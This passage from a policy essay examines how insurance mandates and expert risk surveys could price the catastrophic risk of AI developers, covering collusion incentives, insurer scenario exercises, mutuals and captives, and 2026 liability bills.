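Experts have a reason to answer honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who thinks the risk is above 1% expects that answer to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so giving it seems like the best choice. The same reasoning applies to an expert who thinks the risk is lower. It holds only if each expert believes that enough of the others will be honest too.

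The government can settle these payments without waiting for a disaster that may never happen. But the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If all 100 experts have read the same misleading paper, they can answer honestly and still be wrong, and unlike an insurer, they won't have to pay for the damage.

Developers have a stronger reason to lie. Suppose 100 respondents give an average estimate of 1%, and a developer's fee, set in proportion to that average, is $100 million. If the developer lowered its own estimate from 1% to zero, it would save $1 million, far more than it could earn by being honest. Trout suggests making the rewards much larger, or ignoring a developer's estimate when calculating its own fee. Under the second remedy, a developer could still raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating. Trout counts on this temptation to break up any agreement among developers to answer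 low. It might, but the exaggerated estimates would also distort the survey.

Developers who kept to such an agreement could even earn rewards for lying. If a group agreed to answer "1% or below" and to predict that hardly anyone else would, their answer would look surprisingly common, though their predictions would score badly. Trout would fine colluders heavily, reward whistleblowers and ensure that the vast majority of respondents were independent experts.

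He would also bar participants from surveying experts shortly before the official survey, because the method fails if people already know how the others will answer. Published surveys may already give them some idea. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which more than 2,500 AI experts gave a median chance of 5% that AI causes an extinction-level event.

Trout's sample survey question is about an AI trained with a given amount of computing power, and he also recommends basing the fee on computing power. Two developers with equally large training runs would then pay the same fee, however different their safeguards, unless the survey also included questions about each developer.

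Outsiders might learn more from how the government spent the fees. Trout would use them to top up developers' contributions to safety research, with larger top-ups for projects that more developers support. Under the formula he borrows, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no top-up. The projects that developers chose to fund would be a clue to which dangers they take seriously.

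### Pricing disasters that have not happened

The survey would estimate how likely a disaster is but leave an agency to estimate its cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest asking insurers to estimate the cost, as the US Treasury already does for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers calculate what they and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider at about the same time. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses passed $240 billion.

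Since 2017, insurers with at least $10 million of premiums in the relevant lines have had to take part, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run. An AI version would be cheap compared with almost any other proposal here.

Asking insurers to price specific AI disasters would be especially useful for finding silent cover. To price an AI-run attack on hospital computers, for example, an insurer would have to go through its policies and count how many would pay. Trout (2026) also favors such exercises in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. His earlier case studies suggest that insurers price a catastrophe fairly well once they know they are covering it. Their worst mistakes, such as terrorism cover before 2001 and cover for businesses that closed during the pandemic, involved risks they hadn't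 thought about.

However, the exercise wouldn't produce a price signal. An insurer that estimates it would lose $3 billion in a scenario has given no opinion on how likely the scenario is, and it pays nothing if its estimate is poor. The Treasury also receives the results in combined, anonymous form. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off others, which would make it much harder to estimate than a plane crash in Virginia.

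### When insurers make their customers safer

An insurance mandate is more useful if insurers make developers more careful, and the history of workplace accidents suggests they could. Trout reports that after American law made employers clearly liable for injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery also contributed, and it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

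The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They point out that an insurer facing competition may not profit from making its customers safer. If an insurer spends $2 million helping a developer cut its expected losses by $5 million a year, a competitor that spent nothing can offer the developer a premium $5 million lower. The first insurer has to match it and never gets its $2 million back.

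Insurers can also reduce what they pay without reducing the harm. Some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, so that no evidence of negligence would exist. This protected the insurer, but the company didn't learn how the hackers got in.

Both sides agree that specialized insurers do better, and Trout finds that nearly all the prominent successes involve mutuals. But he admits that both sides, himself included, have mostly collected examples of success and failure. These don't show how often insurers succeed, so they are weak evidence about what would happen with AI.

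A single insurer for the whole industry would have no competitor to undercut it, but it could keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low, because under ordinary negligence law courts usually judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. The insurer would want the worst developers to catch up but would have little reason to help the best ones improve. This is a serious worry about the AI mutual, which would set standards for nearly every developer. To fix this, Trout proposes making developers pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless.

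Based on the record of cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could price an individual AI developer's safety accurately enough to reward it. Trout partly concedes this but thinks insurers could still charge by rough measures, such as a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, which would at least discourage reckless growth. But outsiders would mostly learn the company's size from such a premium.

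### If nobody will sell the cover

A law requiring insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban. At the limits specialist insurers offer today, a developer would need at least 40 policies to get $2 billion in coverage.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. This is a good answer when the premium is high because the model is dangerous, but a poor one when insurers refuse everybody because they can't judge the risk, since even the safest developer would have to stop. Trout wants to avoid that outcome, so he would have the state force insurers to offer cover if necessary. But a forced sale would no longer show that the insurer was confident.

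The law could let developers insure through captives (insurers they own), as Google and Microsoft already do for some of their risks. Large developers would then meet the requirement without outside scrutiny, while smaller ones would have to pay market prices. Trout would therefore ban captives that insure only their parent. He would also refuse to let developers show that they have enough money instead of insuring, although for a company as rich as Anthropic such proof would protect victims as well as a $2 billion policy.

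Pooling can also hide differences in risk from outsiders. Suppose that each of the five developers from earlier, four with a 1% chance of a loss and one with a 5% chance, buys $2 billion of cover. The expected loss is $20 million a year for each of the four safer developers and $100 million for the fifth. A mutual that charged everyone the same would need $36 million from each to cover expected losses. The safer developers would overpay, and outsiders couldn't tell from the premiums that the fifth was more dangerous. A mutual could charge by risk instead, but its members would have to agree on which of them was the most dangerous, and they might keep the answer private.

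Weil and Trout disagree about how to get accurate premiums. Weil relies on competition, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims and one that charges too much loses clients. Trout prefers a single insurer, because competitors might charge too little to win customers and would invest less in preventing losses. Trout's version would make it easier for outsiders to compare developers' premiums, because one insurer would probably judge every developer by the same method, though its premiums might be too high or too low overall.

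In either version, outsiders would need to see the insurer's reasoning. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He thinks this is necessary because the premium is unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks, where the insurer would run out of money too. Outsiders would probably learn more from the assessment than from the premium, since an assessment can separate the danger from the insurer's markup.

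### Bills and laws so far

The law firm Steptoe (2026) listed the state laws on AI developers enacted by early August, including ones in Illinois, New York and Virginia. The laws' titles concern safety measures, transparency and independent verification, not insurance.

The closest thing to an insurance mandate in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026 that would make the largest developers hire licensed organizations to audit how they manage risk. Weil says Congress would need to amend it to add insurance. He objects that under such plans developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did, and as banks that sold mortgage securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

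Other proposals would change who can sue or what developers must do. A bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill on AI safety and security (Ghaffary, 2026, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*).

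The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks this law would work better than new rules. But few precedents address whether the developer or the customer should pay when an AI agent causes harm. An insurer selling liability cover today would have to guess how courts will rule as well as how the model will behave, and would probably charge extra for both.

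Developers disagree about how much liability they should bear. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". According to the synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the shield would apply if the developer hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and a transparency report.

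A shield like this would probably lower the price of insurance even though the model had not changed. Suppose a developer has a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster for which it would be liable under current law, and the shield would apply in nine out of ten such cases. The insurer's expected yearly loss would fall from 2% of the cover to 0.2%, and the premium would probably fall sharply. Someone who didn't know the law had changed might think the developer had become much safer.
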